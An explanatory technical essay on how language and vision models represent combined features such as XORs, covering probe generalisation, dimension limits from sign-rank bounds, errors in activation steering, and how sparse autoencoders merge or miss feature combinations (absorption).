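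*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that probes on all the vision models it covers improved as the training combinations became more diverse. Pre-training on large image collections helped, but the probes still needed diverse combinations. The probes were non-linear, so some of the improvement may come from learning the interactions between features rather than learning to ignore them.

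Kutluozen and colleagues varied one background feature, visual style. They drew the same arrangements of objects in two styles, trained linear probes on one and tested them on the other. In DINOv3-B/16, a vision model from Meta, the information that held for both styles was concentrated in the first 32 to 64 principal components, the directions with the most variation. This is what the salience account predicts.

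*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes truth probes for Llama-3.1-8B that were trained on single statements. All of them generalised to statements joined by "and" and by "or", and on several topics they did better with "and". This is a weak test for the XOR question because a probe that only detects whether each part matches the facts would pass it. More matching parts make both kinds of compound more likely to be true. Negation is a harder test because it reverses the relation between matching the facts and being true.

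Some failures to generalise have nothing to do with combined directions. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic equations, and of statements that require counting several cities, can be read only from much later layers than the truth of simple facts. In earlier layers, a probe trained on simple facts fails on equations because the model has not yet computed whether they are correct.

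They also found that truth directions change when the prompt asks the model to judge correctness, and that this instruction can help probes transfer to other factual tasks. The instruction looks like a background feature that interacts with truth, but it may also make the model compute something it otherwise wouldn't. An earlier result they cite is just as ambiguous. Truth probes trained on a single task transferred badly, and Liu and colleagues (2024) improved them by training on more than 40 diverse datasets. Diverse data removes both XORs and ordinary correlations, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them had hurt transfer.

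Almost all the evidence that an XOR breaks a probe trained on labels therefore comes from negation, where the model needs the XOR. For XORs with no evident use, such as the XOR of speaker and truth, the probe generalised well in the one published transfer test.

### What can a probe builder do?

The calculations suggest varying the background features in the training data, and even a small share of varied examples helps a lot. The features should vary independently of one another, because if two always change together, their product is constant and the XOR of a with both of them stays perfectly correlated with a. A builder can vary only the features that she thinks of and is able to change. To find out whether a particular feature matters, she can leave all examples in which it is true out of the training data, then test the probe on them. If accuracy falls but AUROC doesn't, the feature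 has only shifted the scores, and a new threshold will fix the probe. If AUROC also falls, an interaction is likely, and the probe needs new training data.

Another common method is to train a probe on the difference between the activations of paired texts that differ only in a, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru". The subtraction removes whatever the two texts share, including the vector for b, but it doesn't remove the interaction, because the difference is 2(v_a + b·v_ab). If b is the same in all pairs, the XOR stays in the probe at full strength. Isolating v_a requires averaging over pairs with b true and pairs with b false, as Marks and Tegmark do with plain and negated statements. Pairing therefore removes many ordinary correlations, but the pairs still need to be varied. Pairs are also impossible to write when a can't be changed without changing much else.

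The most awkward problem is that a probe can use XORs of single words to succeed for the wrong reason. Marks had long doubted that the small models in the original CCS research understood their prompts, which contained a film review followed by a claim about its sentiment. If models represent XORs of words, the probes may have worked without that understanding. Suppose that "great" occurs in 60% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. A probe could judge the claim correct when the review contains "great" and the claim says "positive", or when neither is the case, and it would be right 70% of the time. Neither word helps by itself, since each review appears with both claims. Adding up such XORs for "awesome", "boring" and other words would raise the accuracy further, without the model having to represent whether the claim is true.

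To test whether a probe relies on particular words, a builder can use reviews that contain none of the obvious ones, though less obvious ones remain. Running the same probe on a model with shuffled weights, a common control, is not enough. In Marks's shuffled LLaMA, single words were readable but their XOR was not, so a probe that depends on XORs of words would fail there, and the builder could wrongly conclude that it had found something deeper in the trained model. A more suitable control is a classifier that takes as input only the words of the text and their pairwise products. But LLaMA 2's 32,000 tokens form about 512 million pairs, so with a few thousand labelled texts the builder has to guess in advance which pairs to include.

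## How many features does a model have if combinations count?

Marks also objected that the RAX claim would give a model far more features than anyone had supposed. Suppose a model represents a, b and c, and the claim holds for every pair of features it represents. Then the model also represents a XOR b, a XOR c and b XOR c. Since a XOR b is now a represented feature, the claim also applies to it and c, which adds a XOR b XOR c. In a set of N features, every subset of two or more has its own XOR, which makes 2^N − N − 1 XORs. That is 4 for three features, 1,013 for ten and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

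Marks saw two ways to resist this conclusion. The XORs might be readable by accident and so take up no extra dimensions, or the model might combine basic features without combining the results again. Even accidentally readable XORs take up some dimensions, though, because an XOR is readable only if the activations contain an interaction term, and interaction terms need dimensions. Stopping at pairs would greatly reduce the number of features, since a hundred basic features have only 4,950 pairwise XORs.

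### Pairs, triples and larger groups

The formula with an interaction term extends to any number of features. In the ±1 coding, write the features as a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_N. Then

x = c + Σ aᵢ·vᵢ + Σ aᵢaⱼ·vᵢⱼ + Σ aᵢaⱼaₖ·vᵢⱼₖ + …

where the sums run over single features, pairs, triples and so on, up to the product of all N. Each product is the XOR of its features, up to a sign. There are 2^N vectors for 2^N cases, so the formula fits any set of activations exactly. It rests on a standard fact, which *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC^0* (2019) also uses: the products form an orthogonal basis for the functions of N bits. To find the vector for one group of features, multiply the activation in each case by that group's product and average over all cases. For two features, this gives a quarter of the second difference, as before.

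The additive picture keeps only c and the sum over single features. Shah's decay postulate is weaker, since it allows the later sums but predicts that their vectors get shorter. Whether the additive picture is then a good approximation depends on the number of features, because larger groups are also more numerous. Suppose 100 features are independent, each is true half the time, and each feature added to an XOR divides its vector's length by 25. The single features then account for 92% of the variation in the activations. If each added feature divides the length by only ten, they account for 59%, even though each XOR's vector is short. With 1,000 features and the 25-fold decay, they account for only about 40%.

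### What fits into 5,120 dimensions

LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 entries, which sets hard limits on what probes can read from them. The table gives the largest number of features for which each kind of reading is possible, assuming every combination of the features can occur.

| What the activations must provide | Largest number of features |
|---|---|
| an independent direction for each feature and each pairwise XOR | 100 |
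| the same, with three-way XORs | 31 |
| the same, with four-way XORs | 19 |
| a probe for every Boolean function | 12 |
| a probe for every XOR, of any size | at most 24 |

The first three rows are simple counts. A hundred features and their 4,950 pairs need 5,050 directions, while 101 features would need 5,151.

For every Boolean function of N features to have a linear probe, linear probes must be able to separate any subset of the 2^N activations from the rest. In d dimensions, this is possible for at most d + 1 points. Any d + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no flat boundary can separate those groups. For example, the four corners of a square split into two diagonal pairs, and the diagonals cross. With d = 5,120, 2^N can be at most 5,121, which allows 12 features (4,096 activations) but not 13 (8,192).

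Reading only the XORs is easier, because the vectors in the formula don't have to be independent. In the earlier example with activations at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (0.2, 0.2), lines in a plane can read a, b and their XOR, although three independent directions would need three dimensions. The number of dimensions needed to read every XOR depends on the sign-rank of a table with a row for each XOR and a column for each case, where each entry is the XOR's value in that case, written as plus or minus one. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) defines sign-rank as the smallest rank of any matrix of real numbers with the same pattern of signs. If probes can read every XOR, the dot products of their weights with the activations reproduce all the signs, so the sign-rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions. A probe's threshold counts as one extra dimension, so the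 limit is 5,121.

Forster proved in 2002 that this table has a sign-rank of at least 2^(N/2). Alon and colleagues give a short version of the proof. Let k be the number of dimensions and M = 2^N the number of cases, which is also the number of XORs if we include the single features and the XOR of no features.

1. Scale every activation and every probe's weight vector to length 1. This doesn't change any sign.
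2. Stretch the space until the activations, scaled back to length 1, are spread evenly over all directions, and adjust the probes so that every sign stays the same. Forster's main lemma shows that this is always possible, after at most a tiny shift of the vectors. For any probe w, the squares (w·x)² then add up to M/k over the M cases.
3. Add up the absolute values |w·x| over all M probes and all M cases. No value exceeds 1, so each is at least as large as its square, and the total is at least M²/k.
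4. Because every probe gets every sign right, the total also equals the sum of w·x times the table's entries. Any two different XORs agree in exactly half the cases, so the rows of the table are perpendicular. The table can therefore lengthen a vector by a factor of at most √M, which limits the total to M·√M.
5. Together, these give M²/k ≤ M·√M, so k is at least √M.

The argument works because the XORs are uncorrelated with one another, so a direction that helps to read one of them contributes little to reading the others. √M is 4,096 for 24 features but about 5,793 for 25, which is too many.

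The proof doesn't show that 24 features are achievable. Alon and colleagues note that nobody has proved a bound much above the square root of the table's width for any explicit table, so the real limit may be lower. The readouts would also be very faint, because 24 features have almost 17 million XORs, and weighted sums of 5,120 entries could explain on average at most 0.03% of the variance of each. If every readout has to be within 1/4 of the right value, it must explain at least 75% of the variance, and the limit falls back to 12 features.

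Probes need fewer dimensions if they may make mistakes, at least when there are very many features. In *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026) fix one activation per case. They then require that for every XOR, and however often each case occurs, some probe is wrong on at most a fixed share of inputs. The number of dimensions must still grow at least in proportion to N, but about N^√N are enough, up to constants in the exponent. Ignoring the constants, this is less than 2^(N/2) only beyond 256 features, so we can't tell from it whether LLaMA-2-13B could exceed 24.

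If a represented feature is one that a probe always reads correctly, the strongest form of RAX is still false for any model of this width that represents 25 features that can occur in every combination. Marks's experiments are far from this limit because he tested XORs of only a few features at a time. His results are compatible with a model that has readable XORs for many pairs of features but few larger groups.

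### Sparse inputs need less room

The limit of 100 features with all their pairwise XORs assumes that the directions are all independent. Superposition relaxes this requirement when inputs are sparse. Garg and colleagues show that if at most k of m features are present at once, about k²·log m dimensions are enough to read the features linearly to within a fixed error, using random vectors.

With ε = 1/2, which is enough for a threshold to work, their calculation guarantees room for about 360,000 features in 5,120 dimensions if no more than five are present at once. With six present, the guarantee drops to about 7,000, and with eight to about 150, fewer than the 5,120 that perpendicular directions would provide. It falls this fast because it covers the worst case, in which all the interference adds up in the same direction. Garg and colleagues also prove that the number of dimensions needed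 still grows roughly quadratically in k when features are only true or false and the probe has a threshold.

When features are sparse, far more of their pairwise XORs are true than their pairwise ANDs. If ten of 1,000 features are true, 9,900 of the 499,500 pairwise XORs are true, since each true feature differs from 990 false ones, but only 45 of the ANDs are. A model can therefore store the features and their ANDs in superposition, with 55 vectors present at a time, and each XOR can be read as a + b − 2(a AND b).

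With random directions, the interference in such a reading typically has a standard deviation of about 0.10 for a single feature or an AND. A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 is then almost five standard deviations from either value. The probe for the XOR combines three readings, one of them with double weight, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.25, so it would be wrong roughly 2% of the time. Superposition thus allows about 1,000 features with readable pairwise XORs instead of 100, but with some errors.

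### Two features or one variable with four values?

The dimension limits depend on what we count as a feature, which the shape of the activations does not always determine. For example, suppose two features, with values a and b of ±1, and their XOR have perpendicular vectors of equal length. In units of that length, the four activations have the coordinates (a, b, ab).

| Case | a | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
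| neither | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| only a | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| only b | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| both | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Any two rows differ in exactly two coordinates, so the four points are equally far apart and form a regular tetrahedron. But a single variable with four mutually exclusive values produces the same shape if each value has its own vector and these vectors are equally long and perpendicular to one another.

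The four letters of DNA show why no split of the tetrahedron's corners is inherently the XOR. A and G are purines, A and C have an amino group at the ring position where G and T have an oxygen atom, and C and G bind each other with three hydrogen bonds. Each property divides the letters into two pairs, and each is the XOR of the other two, up to a sign. Chemists have names for all three. A researcher who found the letters at the corners of a regular tetrahedron could report two features (the number needed to identify a letter), three (the number of independent directions) or four (the number of values).

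Larger sets of features also behave this way. N features and all their XORs give 2^N − 1 directions. If these are all equally salient, any two combinations of feature values differ on exactly 2^(N−1) of them, so all 2^N combinations are equally far apart. A model that represented every XOR this strongly would in effect have a separate code for each combination, and the distances between codes would not show which features the combinations share.

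The geometry can fall anywhere between the flat square and the tetrahedron. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* describes the product of two features as a twist, which turns two parallel edges of the flat figure in opposite directions and creates a new perpendicular axis. Here the edges run from "only a" to "both" and from "neither" to "only b". If the XOR's vector is s times as long as the vectors for a and b, the angle between the edges is 2·arctan(s), which is 0° for the square, 33° at s = 0.3 and 90° for the regular tetrahedron. There is a good geometric reason to call a and b the basic features and their XOR the derived one when the angle is small, but not when it is 90°.

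### Which of the readable directions are features?

The most generous rule counts everything that a probe can read as a feature. Neuroscientists use it to measure how many dimensions a population of neurons has by testing every way to divide the experimental conditions into two equal groups. According to *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, two yes-or-no variables allow three such divisions, one of which is the XOR, and three variables allow 35. Three of the 35 are the variables themselves, four are XORs, and the other 28 are functions such as "at least two of the three are true". So if readability makes something a feature, XORs are a minority of the additions, and Marks's count of 2^N − N − 1 is far too low. Twelve independent features would have 2^4096 Boolean functions.

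Salience is more selective, but it needs a cut-off, and a direction can be prominent in one set of texts and faint in another. A related test is whether a readout generalises. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with coloured shapes in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*. They train a decoder to tell circles from triangles using only red objects, then test it on blue ones. If it succeeds, they call the shape "abstract", meaning that its direction does not depend on the colour. By the calculation for linear probes, a readout for a transfers across b when the vector for a is longer than the interaction vector. This gives salience a natural cut-off, because a feature counts if it is stronger than the combinations that could be mistaken for it.

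Fascianelli and colleagues applied the test to neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey looked at one of two targets, and a cue told it whether to stay with its previous choice or shift to the other target. The current choice is therefore the XOR of the previous choice and the rule "shift". In both monkeys, a readout of the current choice generalised across the other conditions, but a readout of the previous choice did not. By this criterion, the XOR was more basic than the previous choice, one of the features that define it. Similarly, truth becomes more prominent than the match between city and country in the later layers of language models.

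The two monkeys did the task equally well, but while the cue was visible, its shape generalised in one monkey and the rule generalised in the other. Fascianelli and colleagues found similar differences among artificial networks that they trained on the same task. So the list of basic features may depend on the particular network and its training as well as on the task.

Other combinations can still be readable under this test. In the first monkey, a decoder could read almost all of the 35 divisions, but only a few generalised. *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) had already reported that neural activity in these areas is both abstract and high-dimensional. Strong vectors for a few variables and weak interaction terms would produce this result. They would also explain why language models can have both readable XORs and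 truth probes that transfer.

A third proposal is to count only the features that the model uses. Causal tests can show whether it uses a particular direction, and use is the right criterion for explaining the model's behaviour. This criterion can't easily produce a total, though, because a direction that has no effect on one set of prompts may have an effect on another. It also gives little information about texts outside the test, where a probe may still detect combinations that the model doesn't use.

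Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a criterion that doesn't require interventions. They allow a feature to have several dimensions, and call it reducible if a rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and a code in which each dog breed has its own direction as an example of parts that are never active together.

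Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the researchers measure how close a set of points comes. One index is the smallest amount of information the two parts share under any rotation. Another is the largest fraction of points in a narrow band around zero along some direction. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of directions from a model's activations, they found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. The circle scored as less reducible than typical clusters. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that those two models use such circles for arithmetic with days and months.

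For two features and their XOR, the criterion gives an ambiguous answer. The flat square splits into two independent parts, a and b. But if the square is rotated by 45 degrees, two corners lie on each axis, so it also splits into two parts that are never active together, and the XOR determines which one is active. The tetrahedron cannot split into independent parts, because that would require the four points to lie in a plane. It is still a mixture of exclusive cases, like the breeds of dog. A researcher can therefore use the criterion to argue that a circle is a single feature, but not to decide whether four points are two features with an XOR or one variable with four values.

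None of these criteria gives a single correct total. Readability and the dimension limits are the relevant facts for estimating how many features a probe might find. Generalisation across contexts seems the most useful criterion for separating basic from derived features, because it can be tested without intervening on the model and its result can change from layer to layer, as the model's representation does.

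### Changing one feature leaves its combinations behind

Interaction terms also matter for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to an activation to switch a feature on or off. Garg and colleagues observe that steering works if the additive picture holds. It is not enough for probes to be able to read the features, because with an interaction term, steering along feature a can go wrong even when a probe reads a perfectly.

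In an activation for "only b", a is −1, b is +1 and their product is −1. Adding 2v_a to switch a on makes both a and b +1 but leaves the product at −1, as if exactly one of the two features were true. No input produces this activation. In the regular tetrahedron, its distances from the four real activations are as follows.

| Real activation | Distance from the steered one |
|---|---|
| both (the target) | 2 |
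| only b (the start) | 2 |
| only a | 2 |
| neither | 3.5 |

The steered activation is no closer to the target than to the starting point. If the XOR's vector is 0.3 times as long as the others, the distance to the target falls to 0.6 while the distance to the starting point stays at 2, so steering mostly works.

Negation is an example of how the error could affect a language model. "Oslo is in Peru" is false, so "Oslo is not in Peru" is true. If a researcher moves the first statement's activation from plain to negated along only the polarity direction, its value along the truth direction doesn't change. Later layers would then receive an activation that represents the negated statement but still marks it as false.

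Many researchers build steering vectors, like probes, from pairs of texts that differ only in a. If b is true in all the pairs, the vector is exactly right for texts where b is true. Where b is false, it shifts the interaction term the wrong way, and the steered activation misses its target by 4|v_ab|. No fixed vector is right in both contexts, because the correct shift depends on b. Balancing b across the pairs gives the vector 2v_a, which misses by 2|v_ab| in each context.

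The errors accumulate with more features. Switching a should reverse every interaction term that contains it, which for 100 features means 99 pairwise terms. If these are perpendicular and each is a tenth as long as v_a, the error from leaving them unchanged is √99/10 times the movement along v_a, or almost as large. Sparse features again reduce the problem, because switching on a adds only the conjunctions of a with features that are already true. Replacing the whole activation with one from a real text avoids the problem, but requires a text that differs from the original only in feature a.

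## What do sparse autoencoders do with combined features?

A probe tests for a feature that a researcher has already chosen. To find features without choosing them first, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and reconstructs each activation as a sum of a few of them. If the additive picture held and training worked perfectly, each dictionary entry would be one feature. In practice, some entries represent combinations of features, including combinations that the language model never computed, and the dictionary probably omits the faint interaction terms that make unused XORs readable.

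### The loss

For an activation x, the autoencoder gives entry i the value fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). It then multiplies each value by that entry's vector dᵢ, adds up the results and adds a constant vector, which gives the reconstruction x̂. An entry is active if its value is above zero. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The vectors dᵢ have length 1, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by halving every value and doubling every vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes this method for models such as Pythia-70M. Some later versions penalise the number of active entries instead of the sum of their values, and TopK autoencoders have no penalty and keep only the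 k largest values.

### What a pair of features costs

Suppose two features add perpendicular vectors v_a and v_b of length 1, and the model adds nothing further when both are present. The activations for "neither", "only a", "only b" and "both" then form a square. An autoencoder with one entry for each feature reconstructs all four perfectly. So does one with three entries, for "only a", "only b" and "both", where the vector for "both" is (v_a + v_b)/√2. The table shows what each input adds to the penalty, in units of λ.

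| Input | Entries for a and b | Entries for "only a", "only b" and "both" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only a | 1 | 1 |
| only b | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1.41 |

The dictionary with the conjunction never has a higher penalty, and it has a lower one whenever a and b occur together. If each feature occurs in 10% of inputs and both occur in 8%, the average penalty falls from 0.20 to 0.15. A penalty on the number of active entries falls further, because the conjunction lowers it from 2 to 1 when both features occur.

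The autoencoder computes this conjunction itself. Its entries are ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and √2·ReLU(a + b − 1), each of which needs one non-linear step. The first two add up to a XOR b, so a probe trained on the entries' values could read an XOR that no linear probe can read from the activations.

A conjunction takes up a dictionary entry that another feature could have had. With a penalty of λ per active entry, the conjunction reduces the loss by λ on each input with both features. An entry for some third feature of length 1 reduces the loss by 1 − λ on each input with that feature, since it removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of λ. At λ = 0.1, the conjunction reduces the loss more if the pair is more than nine times as common as the third feature. As a dictionary grows, the features still without an entry become rarer, so conjunctions of common features should take up a larger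 share of the new entries.

### Pairs in a toy model

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on data with known features. Each input had one of two "colours" and one of two "shapes", each with a strength between 0 and 1. A tiny network stored the four features in two dimensions, with the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. Anders and colleagues then trained autoencoders on the network's activations, using five learning rates and five values of λ.

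When the two strengths were always equal, only one of the five autoencoders that Anders and colleagues plotted for one setting found any of the original features. The other four found directions between the axes, each mixing a colour and a shape. This is weak evidence that the autoencoders failed, because activations with equal strengths all lie on the diagonals, and Anders and colleagues grant that the pairs are probably the more natural description.

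When the features' strengths are independent, the activations fill a square evenly, and the autoencoders found the pairs even more cleanly, because the sparsity penalty is lower on average with entries along the diagonals. The penalty for reconstructing the point (x, y) is |x| + |y| with entries along the axes, which averages 1 over the square, and √2 times the larger of |x| and |y| with entries along the diagonals, which averages 0.94. Penalizing non-orthogonal entries did not help, as one would expect, because the diagonals are as perpendicular to each other as the axes are.

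In another variation, 75% of inputs had only a colour or only a shape. The same calculation gives 0.63 for the axes and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the penalty now favours the original features. More of the autoencoders found these features, but not reliably, and neither λ nor the learning rate had a consistent effect. The remaining failures probably occur because training gets stuck in such a small network. Anders and colleagues expected the problem to shrink with more colours and shapes, because ten of each make 100 pairs, and each pair is much rarer than any of the 20 individual features.

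### Absorption

The saving is largest when one feature never occurs without another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, put four features along perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and trained an autoencoder with four entries. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1, which occurred in 5% of inputs, appear only alongside feature 0, which occurred in 25%. The entry for feature 1 then reconstructed the sum of both features, and the entry for feature 0 was inactive whenever feature 1 was present. They call this feature absorption.

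They also prove that absorption lowers the loss. With separate entries, the loss is 2 on the 5% of inputs with both features and 1 on the 20% with only feature 0, for an average of 0.30. Absorption lowers the average to 0.25 and keeps the reconstruction perfect. The proof lets the combined entry's vector be longer than 1, but absorption still lowers the average, to 0.27, when the length is fixed at 1. Absorption can also happen when feature 1 sometimes appears without feature 0. When this was true of 5% of feature 1's appearances, the entry for feature 0 had a value of 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when feature 0 was alone.

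Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words, where the right answer is known. One of Google DeepMind's published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B has an entry that seems to represent "starts with S". This entry isn't active on the word "short", although a linear probe on the same activations classifies the word correctly. A different entry, for "short", is active instead. Its vector has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main entry's, but its value is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

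Setting the "short" entry to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other entry did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the S direction from the entry's vector. This is good evidence that the model uses "starts with S" for this word, and that the merging with "short" happens only in the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

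### Splitting entries into smaller ones

If many entries are combinations, it should be possible to break them up. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by training a second autoencoder on the vectors of the first one's entries. The first dictionary had 49,152 entries for GPT-2 small, and they rebuilt each entry's vector from about four of the 2,304 entries in the second. The entry for Albert Einstein became a sum of entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

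The smaller entries accounted for 55% of the variation in the vectors. Leask and colleagues also gave another language model, GPT-4o-mini, descriptions of the smaller entries and asked which of five original entries they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 entries, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The smaller entries also resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of similar size trained on GPT-2's activations, which supports the view that large dictionaries partly combine what small ones list separately.

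Some of the remaining 45% may come from interaction terms. If GPT-2 only adds up the features of Einstein, the vector of the Einstein entry is a sum of simpler vectors, and a good enough second autoencoder could rebuild all of it. If GPT-2 looks up the name and stores the result along a separate direction, the vector also contains an interaction term that no sum of those simpler vectors can reproduce. Some of the 45% certainly comes from the imprecision of using only four of 2,304 vectors, and Leask and colleagues did not separate the two sources.

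### Do larger dictionaries settle down?

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of basic features. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume the additive picture and prove that larger dictionaries recover more of the true features, starting with the most common, if each feature often occurs without each of the others and the dictionary allows enough active entries. To illustrate the reasoning, they describe someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. A single word for both would be efficient, but describing a tree on its own would then also require a word for "no sidewalk".

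They tested the prediction with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search. About 70% of the entries in the dictionary of 4,096 had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. One entry in the dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy franchise. The largest dictionary had a separate entry for each.

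Peng and colleagues also found cases where a general entry disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back at larger sizes. An entry for texts that start with "a" was replaced by entries for "ab", "ap" and "as", and then returned. This no longer happened when they raised the limit on active entries in the smaller dictionaries from 32 or 64 to 128, the limit for the largest ones. This fits the earlier calculation, because a TopK autoencoder gains from merging two features only if the limit on active entries is too low to include both.

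The two results may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The GPT-2 dictionaries were trained with a penalty that favors merging at any size, while the embedding dictionaries had a limit that can be loose enough to leave no reason to merge. The models also differ, and nobody has shown that the stable directions are the ones an embedding model uses. The theory also leaves out interaction terms. One could add a AND b as another feature, but it is active only when a and b both are, and Peng and colleagues show that this kind of dependence leaves its direction partly undetermined. For example, a multiple of a's vector can be subtracted from the vector for a AND b and added back by adjusting a's value. This changes neither the activation nor when either entry is active.

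### Remedies

Most remedies change the training so that the dictionary keeps its general entries. Matryoshka autoencoders order the dictionary into nested groups and train each group to rebuild the activation on its own. This encourages the smallest group to learn broad features, while later entries add detail. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), this design recovered general and specific features without absorption on one artificial dataset but could not fully rebuild another, in which features within the same level were also correlated.

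*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that Matryoshka designs reduce absorption in which the general entry becomes inactive, but remain prone to a milder form, in which the general entry's value tends to be smaller when a specific entry's value is large. A classifier built from the general entry could still miss cases, depending on its threshold.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises entries that a second autoencoder can break up. In GPT-2 large, with the same average number of active entries, entries were active together less often and matched their descriptions better, but the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. *C²R* (2026) instead penalises redundant values, on the ground that absorption concerns when entries are active, which their vectors determine only indirectly.

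A penalty on entries that can be broken up would help in studying interaction terms if it worked well. The sparsity penalty can produce an entry for "both" whose vector is just v_a + v_b, and this second penalty would remove it. Any entry for the pair that remained would have to contain something the separate features don't supply, which would point to a combination in the model. In dictionaries trained without this penalty, an entry for a pair could come from the sparsity penalty or from a combination in the model.

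### Why a faint XOR is likely to be missing

Activating an entry lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. When the penalty is λ per active entry and the entry supplies a perpendicular component of length α, the condition is λ < α², as *HiPACE* (2026) notes for the specific entries of Matryoshka autoencoders. Because the gain depends on the square of the length, it shrinks quickly as a direction gets weaker.

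Suppose that, in the ±1 coding, v_a and v_b have length 1 and the interaction vector v_ab has length 0.1. In the 0 and 1 coding, feature a then adds a vector of length about 2, and "a AND b" adds the second difference, 4·v_ab, which has length 0.4. A dictionary entry for a lowers the squared error by about 4 wherever a is present, and an entry for the interaction lowers it by 0.16 wherever a and b are both present. So any λ between 0.16 and 4 gives a dictionary that has an entry for a but none for the interaction.

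A dictionary entry for the interaction is even less useful when a and b are rare. If each occurs in 1% of the training text, independently, they occur together in 0.01%. Over the whole text, the entry for the interaction then lowers the error by about 1/2,500 as much as the entry for a. Marks's statements paired "Alice" and "not" in a quarter of cases, but researchers train dictionaries on general text, where the two rarely occur together.

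A dictionary entry for the XOR is the least likely outcome. When features are sparse, their XOR is true far more often than the conjunction that carries the same information, so an entry for it would add to the sparsity penalty far more often.

The dictionary may still capture the interaction if the penalty has already produced an entry for "both". Training fits that entry's vector to the average activation of inputs with both features, which includes the interaction term, so capturing the term doesn't increase the penalty. Without such an entry, the term stays in the reconstruction error, x − x̂.

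The usual quality checks would not reveal that an XOR is missing from the reconstruction. One check replaces the model's activations with the reconstruction and measures how well the model still predicts text. A score of 100% means it predicts as well as with the original activations, and 0% means it does no better than with the activations set to zero. Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary for GPT-2 small, with 98,304 entries, scores 98%. If the model doesn't use an XOR, removing it would not lower this score.

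Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary preserves the XORs in Marks's experiments. A researcher could train the same probe for has_alice XOR has_not on the activations, on their reconstructions and on the reconstruction errors. If the probe succeeded on the activations and the errors but not on the reconstructions, the dictionary would have missed the XOR. A successful probe on the values of the dictionary entries would prove little, because the autoencoder can produce an XOR from a purely additive activation. Claflin proposes a more direct remedy in *Feature Integration Spaces*, which is to model the interactions separately. He trains one part of the network to identify features and another to capture how they combine.

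### What the size of a dictionary measures

The researcher chooses the number of dictionary entries before training, so that number is not a finding about the model. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 at 768 entries to 1.14 at 98,304, with smaller gains at each doubling but no clear end. Even if the error stopped falling, that would not show how many features the model has, because a dictionary can perfectly reconstruct combinations of three colours and three shapes with six entries, one for each colour and shape, or with nine, one for each combination.

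A sparse autoencoder can use several entries for a single feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations vary only along one direction v, infinitely many different TopK dictionaries rebuild them exactly. For example, two entries can lean away from v on opposite sides so that their sum points along v. If each leans by 80 degrees, neither resembles v, and both have values almost three times as large as the feature's strength. TopK limits only the number of active entries, so it doesn't discourage this as a penalty on the sum of their values would. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* explains that curved features, such as the circle of weekdays, also need a group of entries because no single direction covers the whole curve.

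A list of dictionary entries also doesn't determine how the entries work together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that the entries add up in the reconstruction, but later layers can make their effects on the output reinforce or suppress one another. So even if a dictionary contained only basic features, the model could still combine them in later layers.

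The number of directions that recur across dictionaries is more informative than the number of entries in one. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on five different collections of text and found that 26% to 59% of the directions in one had a match in another. For principal components, which also depend on the data, the share was usually zero and never above 15%. But no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together in its training text. So even the recurring directions reflect which features occur separately in the text, as well as how the model represents them.
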